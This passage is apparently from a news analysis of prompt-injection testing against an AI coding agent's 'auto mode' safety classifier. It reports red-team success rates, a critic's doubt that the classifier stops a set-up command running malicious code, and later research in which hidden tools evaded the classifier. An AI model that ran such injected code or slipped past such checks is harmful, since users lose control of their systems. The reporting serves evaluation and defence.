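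The prompt injection results are harder to credit to the classifier. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude 5 models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with the safeguards off, only 0.09% succeeded, or about two of 2,160, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a routine set-up command runs somebody else's malicious code. Two months later, Wu and colleagues' hidden tools posed much the same problem, and auto mode missed most of them.
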